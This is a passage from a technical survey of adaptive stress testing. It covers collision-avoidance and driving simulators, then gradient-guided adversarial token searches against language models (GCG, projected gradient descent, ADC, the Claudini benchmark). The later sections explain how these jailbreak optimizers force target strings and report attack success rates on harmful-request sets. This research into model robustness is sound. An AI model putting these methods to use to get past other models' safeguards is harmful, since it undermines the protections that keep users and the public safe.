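Lee and colleagues set c to 100. Suppose one seed has an average reward of −40 after 10 tries, and another has −60 after 2. Their values are −40 + 50 = 10 and −60 + 111 = 51, so the search tries the second seed again despite its worse average.

The number of possible seeds is enormous, and a search that tried a new one on every visit to a node would never learn which are good to start with. Progressive widening prevents this by allowing a new seed only while the node has fewer than kNᵅ seeds, where N is the number of visits to the node. With the settings used for ACAS X, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node gets its first seed on the first visit, its second on the third visit and its third on the sixth. After 2,000 visits it has about 320 seeds, each tried about six times on average.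 Double progressive widening, a variant common in later driving studies, also limits how many different next states the tree stores for each action. This second limit has no effect when the actions are seeds, because each seed leads to only one next state.

Like token numbers, seeds are only labels, so a good result with one seed doesn't help predict the result with the next. The search can't improve a promising disturbance by adjusting it slightly, so it has to draw another one, and it learns only which opening sequences to visit more often. Each seed also sets every disturbance in its time step, so the search can't keep a useful acceleration while removing an unnecessary sensor error.

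Tree search did much better than random simulation on ACAS X. Lee and colleagues looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They started from 100 two-aircraft encounters, drawn from a model of radar data and chosen to make a conflict likely. With 2,000 simulations per encounter, tree search found near mid-air collisions in 18 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none at any of the time limits they tried.

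Several of these failures happened because the simulated pilot took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. If the aircraft crossed in altitude during that time, a pilot who then climbed as instructed could fly toward the other aircraft. In encounters with three aircraft, the search also found a known flaw in how the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. All three received conflicting messages, and none moved out of the way.

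"Most likely" here means most likely under the probability model. In some failures, a pilot suddenly dived toward another aircraft, an event Lee and colleagues consider even rarer than their model implies. The simulator left out the early traffic alerts that would have made pilots aware of each other.

### Differential stress testing

A tester who wants to replace an old system with a new one may care most about situations that only the new one handles badly. Lee and colleagues search for these by running two simulators on the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. The reward adds R if the system under test fails and subtracts R if the baseline fails. If the system under test passes, the reward subtracts its miss distance, and if the baseline passes, the reward adds the baseline's miss distance. The reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both simulations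 at every step. Once the two systems react differently, the simulations diverge, and the same seed can produce a different disturbance in each.

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. They ran one search for paths on which only ACAS X failed and another for paths on which only TCAS failed. Each search covered 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. The first found 28 paths from 10 encounters, and the second found 39 from 22. The number of encounters is a better measure because paths from the same encounter can be near-copies of each other. If both systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time. The result favors ACAS X, as do much larger random simulations, in which it reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

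The individual failures also help explain the difference between the systems. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

### The crosswalk reward

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to driving. A car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while one or two pedestrians cross. Its driving model treats the nearest pedestrian in the road like a slow car ahead, and ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the curb. At each step, the search sets each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity, all as two-component vectors.

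The reward has three cases:

- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian.
- −10,000 − 1,000 × D if the simulation ends without a collision, where D is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
- −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M measures how unusual the disturbance is.

The fixed penalty of 10,000 makes almost any collision score higher than no collision. The distance term ranks the misses, so ending 1 metre from the car (−11,000) scores higher than ending 3 metres away (−13,000). Lee and colleagues used the closest approach during the encounter, but the crosswalk reward uses the distance at the end, so narrowly missing a pedestrian barely improves the score if the car then drives on.

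M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from the expected one in units of standard deviation:

M = √(Σ (aᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²).

The expected disturbance is zero, so the pedestrian is expected to hold course and the sensors to be accurate. If one acceleration component has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the search sets it to 0.3 and everything else to zero, M is 3 and the penalty is log 4, or about 1.4.

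Koren and colleagues use this penalty to stand in for probability, but it ranks some paths in the wrong order. Under their normal distribution, each step lowers the log-likelihood by M²/2, so one step with M = 10 lowers it by 50, while ten steps with M = 1 lower it by 5 in total. The reward subtracts 2.4 for the single violent step and 6.9 for the ten mild ones. A search that maximizes this reward may therefore return a path with one sharp swerve when a gentler path to a collision is far more likely. Two later studies from the same group use M itself as the penalty, which gives the two paths equal penalties and still understates how unlikely the violent step is.

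### A policy that outputs disturbances

Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning solver trains a policy network that takes each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution over disturbances. The solver samples the disturbance from this distribution and learns the distribution's spread separately.

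After each batch of training simulations, trust region policy optimization estimates how much better or worse each disturbance turned out than the policy's usual result from the same state. It then changes the network to make the better disturbances more probable. The algorithm limits how much the distribution can change in one update, because a noisy batch could otherwise ruin a good policy.

Unlike seeds, these disturbances are numbers with a meaningful order. If an acceleration of 0.5 worked better than expected, moving the mean toward it also makes 0.4 and 0.6 more probable. The network also generalizes across states, so what it learns with the car 10 metres away mostly applies at 11 metres. It can adjust each of the six numbers separately. However, it needs access to the simulator's state, while tree search over seeds does not.

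### Simulator steps in the crosswalk study

In the first scenario, a pedestrian starts 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane. In the second, the pedestrian starts 4 metres away, and continuing to walk should lead to a collision. The third has two pedestrians, one on each side. Koren and colleagues counted how many simulator steps each solver used. The table also shows the number of steps tree search used per run.

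| Scenario | Tree search, as reported | Tree search, per run | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.91 × 10⁸ | 4.91 × 10⁶ | 8 × 10⁵ |
| 2 | 1.85 × 10⁶ | 1.85 × 10⁴ | 8 × 10⁵ |
| 3 | 1.61 × 10⁹ | 1.61 × 10⁷ | 1 × 10⁶ |

Koren and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did. This is true of the reported figures for the first scenario (0.16%) and the third (0.06%), but not the second (43%).

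Koren and colleagues averaged the number of steps tree search took over 100 single runs, then multiplied the average by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in the results. They did not apply this factor to reinforcement learning, although its results also depend on chance. Without the factor, reinforcement learning used 16% as many steps as tree search in the first scenario, 43 times as many in the second, and 6% as many in the third.

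Koren and colleagues also counted steps to different endpoints, stopping at the first collision in any simulation for tree search and at the policy's convergence for reinforcement learning. This strengthens the result in the first and third scenarios, where reinforcement learning converged before an average tree search had found a collision. The second scenario is harder to judge, because reinforcement learning may have found its first collision long before it converged. Still, a tester who wanted any collision would have had one from tree search after about 18,500 steps, equivalent to 185 full-length simulations. The study has no random-sampling baseline, which might have done as well in such an easy scenario.

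Reinforcement learning also found collisions with better rewards than tree search did, with rewards of −62, −1.7 and −52 in the three scenarios, against −131, −38 and −161. Much of this gap comes from sensor errors. The best value for an unnecessary sensor error is exactly zero, and a policy can learn to output values close to zero, which a random seed almost never produces. If the seeds draw from the pedestrian model, as in Lee and colleagues' design, an ordinary draw of six numbers has an M of about 2.35 and lowers the reward by about 1.2. Fifty steps of ordinary behavior then lower it by about 60. Koren and colleagues recomputed the tree-search rewards with all sensor errors set to zero and got −71, −15 and −104. This nearly closes the gap in the first scenario but not in the other two.

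### Collisions that no driver could avoid

Koren and colleagues judged the pedestrian to be to blame in the first and third scenarios, so those collisions gave the car's designers nothing to fix. The second scenario exposed a fault in the car, which ignored people until they were already in the road. It was also the scenario in which tree search needed little computation.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to exclude blameless collisions. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that defines minimum safe distances and says how each party must respond once a situation becomes dangerous. A collision counts as a failure only if the car broke these rules in more than a chosen share of time steps. That share also replaces the distance term for simulations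 without a qualifying collision. (The printed formula subtracts a multiple of the share, which would discourage rule-breaking by the car, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

They trained one policy with each reward and drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each. With the original reward, the car had behaved properly in the most common collisions, such as a pedestrian walking into its side. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the simulation.

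In *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), an adversary drives one car on a simulated two-lane highway and chooses at each step among five actions, such as braking or changing lanes. It earns a reward only for a valid collision, meaning one in which it kept a safe distance when cutting in or braking. An invalid collision brings a penalty that grows with how far the adversary was inside the safe distance. The reward has no likelihood term, so the method searches for valid failures whether or not they are likely.

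In a comparison of several methods at 4,000 evaluations each, a genetic algorithm, which evolves fixed sequences of actions by recombining and mutating the best ones, found more valid failures than an earlier reinforcement learning adversary that was rewarded for every collision. A newer learned adversary with the validity reward beat the genetic algorithm. Both learned adversaries could react to the tested car, but only the one with the validity reward beat the genetic algorithm, so being able to react was not enough by itself.

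The full Dynasto method uses 3,000 evaluations for reinforcement learning and another 1,000 for a genetic search over starting positions, speeds and lanes. The genetic search replays action sequences that have already caused failures. The full method found roughly 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning with all 4,000 evaluations. Part of the gain probably comes from the wider range of starting conditions, since the learned adversary always started at the same speed and within narrow ranges of position. The genetic search also contributed, finding 31% more failures on one of the two tested controllers than a version that chose the starting conditions at random.

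Whether a failure counts as valid depends on the safe-distance formula, which assumes that the tested car reacts within 0.2 seconds. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the minimum gap for a cut-in is 10 metres, which the following car covers in 0.4 seconds. With an assumed reaction time of one second, the minimum would be 30 metres, and some of the valid failures would become invalid.

Some simulators have no obvious measure of likelihood. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) let tree search control the eight cars nearest the tested one, each with five possible actions, or 390,625 combinations per step. A realistic probability for each combination is hard to specify because whether a driver changes lanes depends on the surrounding cars. They instead asked people to label traffic situations as dangerous or safe, trained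 a classifier on the labels, and rewarded the search for reaching dangerous situations. Where the classifier was unsure, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead. In one of two starting configurations, this raised the median share of time steps that broke the RSS rules to 32%, from 21% with the distance reward alone. However, the reward no longer favors likely failures.

### Repeated discovery of one failure

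Once a search finds a likely failure, the reward provides no incentive to find a different kind. Corso and colleagues' 2019 study showed this in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 of the best failures found by tree search, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

Corso and colleagues then added a bonus for failures that differ from the best ones found so far. To compare two paths, they divided each into the same number of segments, took the average position in each, and averaged the distances between matching positions. With this bonus and the same number of iterations, the 25 failures included 4 in which a car failed to brake properly for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. The pedestrian still caused the other 15. They left combining this bonus with the RSS reward to future work.

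The bonus measures differences in position, so two collisions with the same cause can count as different if they happen a few metres apart. Humeniuk and colleagues instead describe each failure as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and group similar sequences after the search. This grouping reduced about 200 distinct failures per controller to about 12 patterns.

### Searching without a distance hint

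The distance term requires the tester to know what a near miss looks like, and some failures have no obvious measure of closeness. Without the term, the agent has only a pass-or-fail score and the likelihood reward to guide it. The likelihood reward can even steer the agent away from failures, because a well-built system fails only after unlikely disturbances, and each one lowers the reward.

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) tried an algorithm that other researchers had developed for video games with rare rewards. Go-Explore keeps a pool of places it has reached, called cells. It picks a cell, returns to it by replaying the actions that led there, and then explores with random actions. It more often picks cells with high estimated value and cells it has seldom visited. In the original algorithm, a cell is a simplified picture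 of the game state. To keep the simulator a black box, Koren and Kochenderfer define a cell by the step number and a rounded version of the last disturbance, so very different traffic situations can share a cell.

The experiments used three versions of the crosswalk. The easy version included the distance term, and average behavior led to a collision. The medium and hard versions had no distance term, and the pedestrian started farther away.

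| Version | Distance term | Time steps | Reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | Found a failure | Found a failure | Found a failure |
| Medium | No | 50 | None | Found a failure | Found a failure |
| Hard | No | 100 | None | None | Found a failure |

When several methods found failures, Go-Explore's were the least likely. Reinforcement learning found the most likely failure in the easy version, and tree search found the most likely one in the medium version. Go-Explore's advantage is therefore in finding any failure, however unlikely.

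The medium and hard versions cover the same five seconds of traffic, but the hard version uses steps of 0.05 seconds instead of 0.1, which doubles the number of decisions. Every medium sequence has a counterpart in the hard version that holds each disturbance for two steps, so a tester could probably have made the hard version solvable for tree search by having it choose a new disturbance only every two steps.

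Each solver had a small budget of 100 batches of 500. If the batch size counts simulator steps, each search had 50,000 steps, a sixteenth of what reinforcement learning used in the first scenario of the earlier crosswalk study. This limit may partly explain why reinforcement learning and tree search failed.

Koren and Kochenderfer then used the backwards algorithm to improve every failure they had found. It trains a policy starting from the last step of a known failure path, then from the step before, and so on back to the start. Because training always begins close to a known failure, the policy gets useful rewards from the outset. The likelihood of the failure paths increased for every solver, and in the easy version the paths from tree search and reinforcement learning came close to the best possible reward. However, this second stage used batches ten times as large, and they did not test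 whether ordinary reinforcement learning would have improved as much with the same extra simulation.

### One solver for many starting conditions

The first crosswalk policy worked from a single starting state, so a tester had to train a new policy for each new set of positions and speeds. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), Koren and Kochenderfer instead trained one policy on random starting conditions. They used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Its inputs are the starting conditions and its own previous disturbance, so it does not need the simulator's state.

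Five numbers specified the starting conditions. Splitting each number's range in half gave 32 regions, and the study compared the single policy with solvers run separately at the center of each region.

| Solver | Regions with a collision | Average reward of the collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, run separately | 21 of 32 | −193 |
| Original policy, trained separately | 29 of 32 | −230 |
| Recurrent policy, trained separately | 30 of 32 | −236 |
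| Single policy, tested at the centers | 25 of 32 | −148 |
| Single policy, best result within each region | 32 of 32 | −134 |

At the centers, the single policy found fewer collisions than the separately trained ones, but the collisions it found were more likely. Its average may look better because it excludes difficult starts where the policy found no collisions. In the last row, the single policy could also try many starts per region and keep the best, which the other solvers could not do. Within those limits, it is a good choice because it converged after about 100 training iterations, while the 32 separate recurrent policies were still improving after 500. A grid with three values per number would have required 243 separate policies.

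*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test a ship's collision avoidance system. One policy controls two other ships in 100 traffic situations and sees only part of the simulator's state. It sets up to five waypoints for each ship, choosing a new one only when the ship nears the last, so an episode has at most ten decisions. Sitorus and colleagues chose this design because adversaries that set a ship's acceleration at short intervals tend to produce jerky, unrealistic courses. It also keeps the sequences short, which helped tree search in the crosswalk tests.

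Three reinforcement learning algorithms were each trained for 10 million decisions. Recurrent PPO, which has a memory, caused a collision in 68 of the 100 training situations. Ordinary PPO and soft actor-critic, which have no memory, caused collisions in 58 and 54. This is weak evidence that memory helps. A gap as large as that between 68 and 58 would arise by chance about one time in seven if the 100 outcomes for each algorithm were independent, and ordinary PPO earned a slightly higher reward during training.

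Each algorithm needed at least a million simulated voyages, with ten or fewer decisions per episode. That is far more than a tester would run for one traffic situation, so training is worthwhile only if the policy can be reused. Sitorus and colleagues report that their policy worked across different encounters and could also be made effective against another version of the collision avoidance system.

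## Gradient-guided search over tokens

Tokens, like the random seeds in adaptive stress testing, are labels that a search can't adjust by small amounts. But a language model turns each token into a vector, and its output changes smoothly with those vectors, so a search with white-box access can use the gradient to choose which tokens to try next.

### The token-forcing loss

A gradient needs a score that changes smoothly. Text searches usually choose a target string of tokens t₁, …, t_T and measure how unlikely the model is to print it after the input x:

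L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

This is the token-forcing loss. In the "blue teapot" test, suppose each word is one token. After some input, the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.02 as the first word and "teapot" a probability of 0.1 after "blue". The whole phrase has a probability of 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the loss is −ln 0.002, or about 6.2.

The loss plays the same role as miss distance in driving. If a new input doubles the probability of "blue", the loss falls by 0.69, even though the model still almost always prints something else. A loss of zero means the model is certain to print the phrase. When the loss is below 0.69, the phrase and each of its tokens have a probability above one half, so a model that always picks the most probable next token will print the phrase.

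### A gradient for every possible swap

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains how a discrete input can have a gradient. The paper uses token search for a harmless purpose, to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. A language model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Looking up the embedding of token v gives the same result as multiplying the embedding table by a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 in place v and 0 everywhere else. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector.

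Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position of the string, and let w_v be the embedding of token v. The gradient for entry v of the one-hot vector is the dot product w_v · g. Replacing the current token a with v should then change the loss by about

(w_v − w_a) · g.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give g for every position. That is enough to predict the effect of all of the roughly 640,000 one-token changes to the 20-token string.

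### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built these predictions into Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the starting point for most later token searches. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current string.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient values.
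3. Build 512 candidates. Each one copies the current string and replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 candidates and compute their exact losses.
5. Continue from the candidate with the lowest loss.

In the published algorithm, the search moves to the best candidate even if the current string has a lower loss. The loss can therefore rise, so the tester has to save the best string found so far.

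Here is one step with a vocabulary of five tokens and embeddings of two numbers each. The current string, "run sky", has a loss of 6.2 for the target "blue teapot". The gradient is (−0.5, 0.2) at the first position and (−0.1, 0.6) at the second.

| Token | Embedding | Predicted change, position 1 | Predicted change, position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 0) | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| pot | (2, 1) | −1.5 | −0.8 |
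| sky | (0, 2) | −0.3 | current token |
| run | (−1, 1) | current token | −0.5 |
| tea | (3, −1) | −2.4 | −2.1 |

With a shortlist of two tokens per position, the search keeps "tea" and "pot" for the first position and "tea" and "cup" for the second. Suppose it draws three of these four swaps and runs the model on them.

| Candidate | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| tea sky | 3.8 | 7.0 |
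| pot sky | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| run cup | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The candidate with the best prediction turned out to be the worst of the three. The search moves to "run cup", which raises the target's probability from 0.2% to 1.2%, and computes a new gradient there.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, which gives the standard budget of 256,000 evaluations for a 20-token string. In one test, they searched for inputs that made a model print a given string exactly, with 100 target strings per model. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older method that tries replacements at only one position per step, succeeded for 25% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2 with the same number of candidates. Spreading the candidates over all positions accounts for most of the gap, probably because at many positions no available swap helps much.

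### Why exact trials must follow the gradient

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current embedding, but swapping a token jumps all the way to another embedding. Suppose that on the straight line from "run" to "tea" in the example, the loss after a fraction s of the distance is 6.2 − 2.4s + 3.2s². A tenth of the way along, the linear prediction is 5.96 and the true loss is 5.99. At "tea", the prediction is 3.8 and the true loss is 7.0. The loss is lowest three eighths of the way along, at 5.75, but no token has that embedding.

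*Faster-GCG* (2024) measured how well the gradient's ranking of tokens matched their ranking by exact loss. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Adding a penalty for tokens far from the current one raised it to 0.285, which is consistent with long jumps causing much of the error. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that a model handles abnormally, likewise restricts its search to nearby tokens. The paper describes the large batches in AutoPrompt and GCG as a way to compensate for inaccurate gradients.

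A ranking this poor can still be useful if it removes most of the bad tokens. The shortlists contain 5,120 of the 640,000 possible swaps, and GCG tries at most a tenth of the shortlisted swaps per step. If good swaps are more common in the shortlists than in the whole vocabulary, GCG can find one through exact trials without using the order within each list.

### Relaxing tokens into weights

Another approach lets the search use the points between tokens and return to real tokens later. Each position gets a non-negative weight for every token in the vocabulary, and these weights add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. In the example, weights of 5/8 on "run" and 3/8 on "tea" give the point where the loss is 5.75. Ordinary gradient descent can then take small steps and change all positions at once.

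But users can only type real tokens, so the search has to harden the weights, usually by choosing the token with the largest weight at each position. In this example that token is "run", and the loss returns to 6.2. This problem badly affected early relaxations. Two of them, GBDA and PEZ, never produced a target string in the exact-string test by Zou and colleagues.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) reduces the loss from hardening by applying two projections after each gradient step. One of them, the simplex projection, makes the token weights add up to 1 by subtracting the same amount from each and setting negative results to zero. For example, if a step leaves three tokens with weights 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the projection subtracts 0.15 from each. The new weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0, so the third token drops out.

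The entropy projection then concentrates the remaining weights. It uses the Gini index, 1 − Σp², which is 0 when one token has all the weight. The weights above have an index of 0.455, so to reach a target of 0.3, the projection moves them to about 0.82 and 0.18. The printed algorithm reverses the inequality, probably by mistake, so it would leave spread-out weights alone and spread out concentrated ones. After every step, the search hardens a copy of the weights, computes the exact loss of the resulting string and saves the best string so far.

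Even the hardened tokens may change when their text is tokenized again. If the search picks the tokens "tea" and "pot", the text reads "teapot", which the model's tokenizer may turn into a single token. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) handles this by converting the hardened tokens to text and back before using them.

On Vicuna 1.3 7B, projected gradient descent succeeded on 87% of prompts within 60 seconds, compared with 83% for GCG. An attack counted as successful if the reply matched no phrase on a list of refusals. Geisler and colleagues report that projected gradient descent ran 28.2 iterations per second and GCG ran 0.3, but each GCG iteration tried 256 strings. They ran projected gradient descent on 25 prompts in parallel, divided the time among them, and tuned the method on the same model. Removing the entropy projection raised the average loss only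 from 0.078 to 0.085, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

### Tightening the weights as the search succeeds

Adaptive dense-to-sparse optimization (ADC) links the number of tokens allowed at each position to the search's progress. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that hardening the weights directly made the loss rise sharply. Their search keeps only the S largest weights at each position, where

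S = exp(number of target tokens the model still predicts wrongly).

With a ten-token target and every token wrong, S is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. S falls to 7.4 with two tokens wrong, 2.7 with one wrong, and 1 with none wrong, at which point each position holds a single token. When S is not a whole number, some positions keep one more token than others so that the average is S. For example, if S is 1.2 and there are 20 positions, 4 keep two tokens and 16 keep one.

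Hu and colleagues also have ADC update the weights directly, so a token it has removed can come back on the next step. A common alternative is to compute the weights with a softmax function, which keeps them positive automatically. But the gradient for a token then shrinks with its weight, so a token whose weight falls close to zero can hardly return.

Both the schedule and momentum affected the success rate. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the adaptive rule gave an attack success rate of 96.2%, where success means that a judge model decided the reply followed a harmful request. Fixed limits of one, two and three tokens per position gave 29.0%, 62.3% and 0%. The default search uses strong momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each step. Without it, the rate fell to 4.0%. Here too, a gradient taken at a single point was unreliable, and averaging over many steps seems to have partly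 replaced the exact trials used in GCG.

For a fair comparison, Hu and colleagues gave ADC 16 starting points, so that its maximum compute was 93% of GCG's. (They print GCG's compute as 2.57 × 10⁶ model runs, but the 93% figure only matches 2.57 × 10⁵, which is 500 steps, each with 512 trials plus a gradient computation.) They also tested a hybrid that runs ADC from 8 starting points and, if this fails, runs GCG for 100 steps from the best string. Its maximum compute was 67% of GCG's. The table shows the share of 574 target strings that each search made the model print exactly.

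| Target model | GCG | ADC | ADC, then GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

The hybrid of ADC and single-token swaps performed best on all three models and used the least compute. ADC reduces the loss quickly at first but slows down once the loss is low. At that point, trying single-token swaps and computing the exact loss for each can reduce it further.

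More recent relaxations change how the weights become concentrated. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models Using Exponentiated Gradient* (2025) adds one loss term that controls how spread out the weights are and another that penalizes the difference between the weights and their hardened version.

### The Claudini comparison at equal compute

Most of these methods come from studies that used different targets, budgets and definitions of success. *Claudini* (2026) tested 33 published methods on the same task, which was to find a 15-token input that made the model print 10 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Because the targets were random, the search had to force every token, whereas the first few words of an ordinary sentence make the rest more probable.

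Each search had a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The benchmark counts a forward pass as two operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass as four. For a model with seven billion parameters and a total of 25 input and output tokens, the budget allows about 286,000 forward passes, which is close to the computation used by one standard GCG search.

The results are token-forcing losses on targets not used to develop the methods. They appear to be averages per target token, although the printed formula is a sum. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 the same probability would have a loss of 11.9 per token, and the weakest methods have losses near or above that.

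The table groups the results by family and averages each method's loss over five models. It counts three versions of I-GCG as separate methods. The group without gradients includes BEAST, which the benchmark lists as a discrete method, because BEAST uses no backward pass. It extends a string one token at a time and keeps the best versions.

| Family | Entries | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
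| Gradient-guided token swaps | 22 | 3.23 | 5.5 | 15.97 |
| Continuous relaxation | 6 | 4.44 | 11.1 | 17.77 |
| No gradients | 5 | 10.51 | 13.0 | 15.73 |

Gradients clearly help on this task. The best method without them had more than twice plain GCG's loss of 4.43, even though forward passes alone take less compute. This supports the view that GCG's shortlists are useful even though the candidates within them are poorly ranked. However, better agreement between gradient and loss did not guarantee a better search, since Faster-GCG had improved that agreement but averaged a loss of 10.8.

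The benchmark results also qualify the speed claims for relaxations. Projected gradient descent averaged 4.44 and ADC 4.47, about the same as GCG. However, *Claudini* removed parts of some methods that their developers had designed for other goals, such as extra weight on the first target token in projected gradient descent, so a method may rank low because it depended on those parts.

The strongest published method on Qwen-2.5-7B, a version of I-GCG that changes how gradients pass through the model's layers, had a loss of 4.02. The researchers then tuned each method's settings for 100 trials with Optuna, a Bayesian search program, which reduced the loss to 2.45. A variant designed by a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.26.

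If each of the ten target tokens had a loss of 2.45, the model would print them all about once in 40 billion attempts. With a loss of 0.26 per token, it would do so about 7% of the time. Some individual targets must have had much lower losses than the average.

The agent's variant, v82, builds on ADC. It runs several searches in parallel and sums their losses instead of averaging them, so each search's step size no longer depends on how many run together. It also rescales the gradient at the model's normalization layers. Neither idea is new, and *Claudini* found that agents mostly recombined existing methods and adjusted their settings. An agent that started with only GCG and internet access reached a training loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 for one that started with the whole library.

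The ranking also depends on the target model:

| Target model | GCG | ADC | I-GCG, tuned | Agent's v82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 8.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 6.63 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 4.25 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 0.27 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 4.47 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

On Llama-2-7B, v82 did slightly worse than plain GCG. ADC was also weak on that model, as in the exact-string test by Hu and colleagues, so Llama 2 may be unusually hard for relaxation methods. On Gemma-2-2B, untuned ADC beat every other method in the benchmark.

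The agent had an advantage over the tuning program, Optuna, because it developed its methods on the first three models in the table, while Optuna used only Qwen-2.5-7B. The last two models are a fairer test because neither the agent nor Optuna used them. On those two, v82 averaged 1.09 and the tuned I-GCG averaged 1.94, so the agent's lead persists but is smaller than on Qwen.

The lowest loss came from placing the target inside the input, which is possible because the input is longer than the target. This works because models often repeat recent text from their input. Another agent, GPT-5.5, found this shortcut within eight attempts and reached a loss of 0.04. *Claudini* left the result out of its main comparison because it doesn't measure the quality of an optimizer. However, the result shows that searches making hundreds of thousands of small changes can miss a solution that is easy to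 describe in words, which is the kind an attacker model might write directly.

### Getting candidates without a gradient

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. Several recent searches keep GCG's exact trials but choose the candidates differently. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replace the backward pass with a prediction. During earlier searches, they record the model's internal state and the true gradient at each token, then fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the internal state. To predict the gradient in a new search, they only have to run the model as far as the layer that supplies the internal state.

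The predicted gradients worked about as well as exact ones. On Qwen2.5-3B, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 19.4% and 17.2%. Wherever the search with predicted gradients succeeded, it produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful strings per unit of time.

That speedup would not carry over to the original GCG settings. With 512 trials per step, the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the computation, so removing it would save almost nothing. The experiments must have used far fewer trials per step. A tester also has to fit a new formula for each model, objective and type of prompt, and the reported speed excludes the time this takes.

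Ciosek and colleagues also tested a random string with no search, which succeeded on 8.1% of the HarmBench requests for Llama-2-7B. GCG succeeded on 17.2%, so almost half of its successes might need no optimization. A more informative control would propose random swaps but still select among them by exact loss. Without that control, we can't tell how much the gradient's predictions add to testing swaps by trial.

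*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) takes candidates from a diffusion language model, which learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides. The search hides one position and gets the diffusion model's most probable tokens for it. It then computes the exact loss of each resulting string on the target model and keeps the best string. Early strings still contain gaps, which an ordinary language model can't process, so the diffusion model fills them all in a single pass before scoring.

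This search needs the target model's token probabilities but not its weights. The proposals favor readable text, which narrows the search much as writing whole prompts does. But they don't indicate which token would lower the loss, so that information has to come entirely from the trials.

Half of ADAPT's steps use gradient-guided swaps, and the other half use tokens to which the model assigns high probability at that position, which can be found without a backward pass. Cardoso and colleagues found that the starting string strongly affected whether GCG succeeded, and that parallel runs often ended with very different losses. ADAPT therefore builds its starting strings with several independent searches and prevents the descendants of one from crowding out the others. On features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT consistently found stronger activations than GCG.

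### Low loss and real failure

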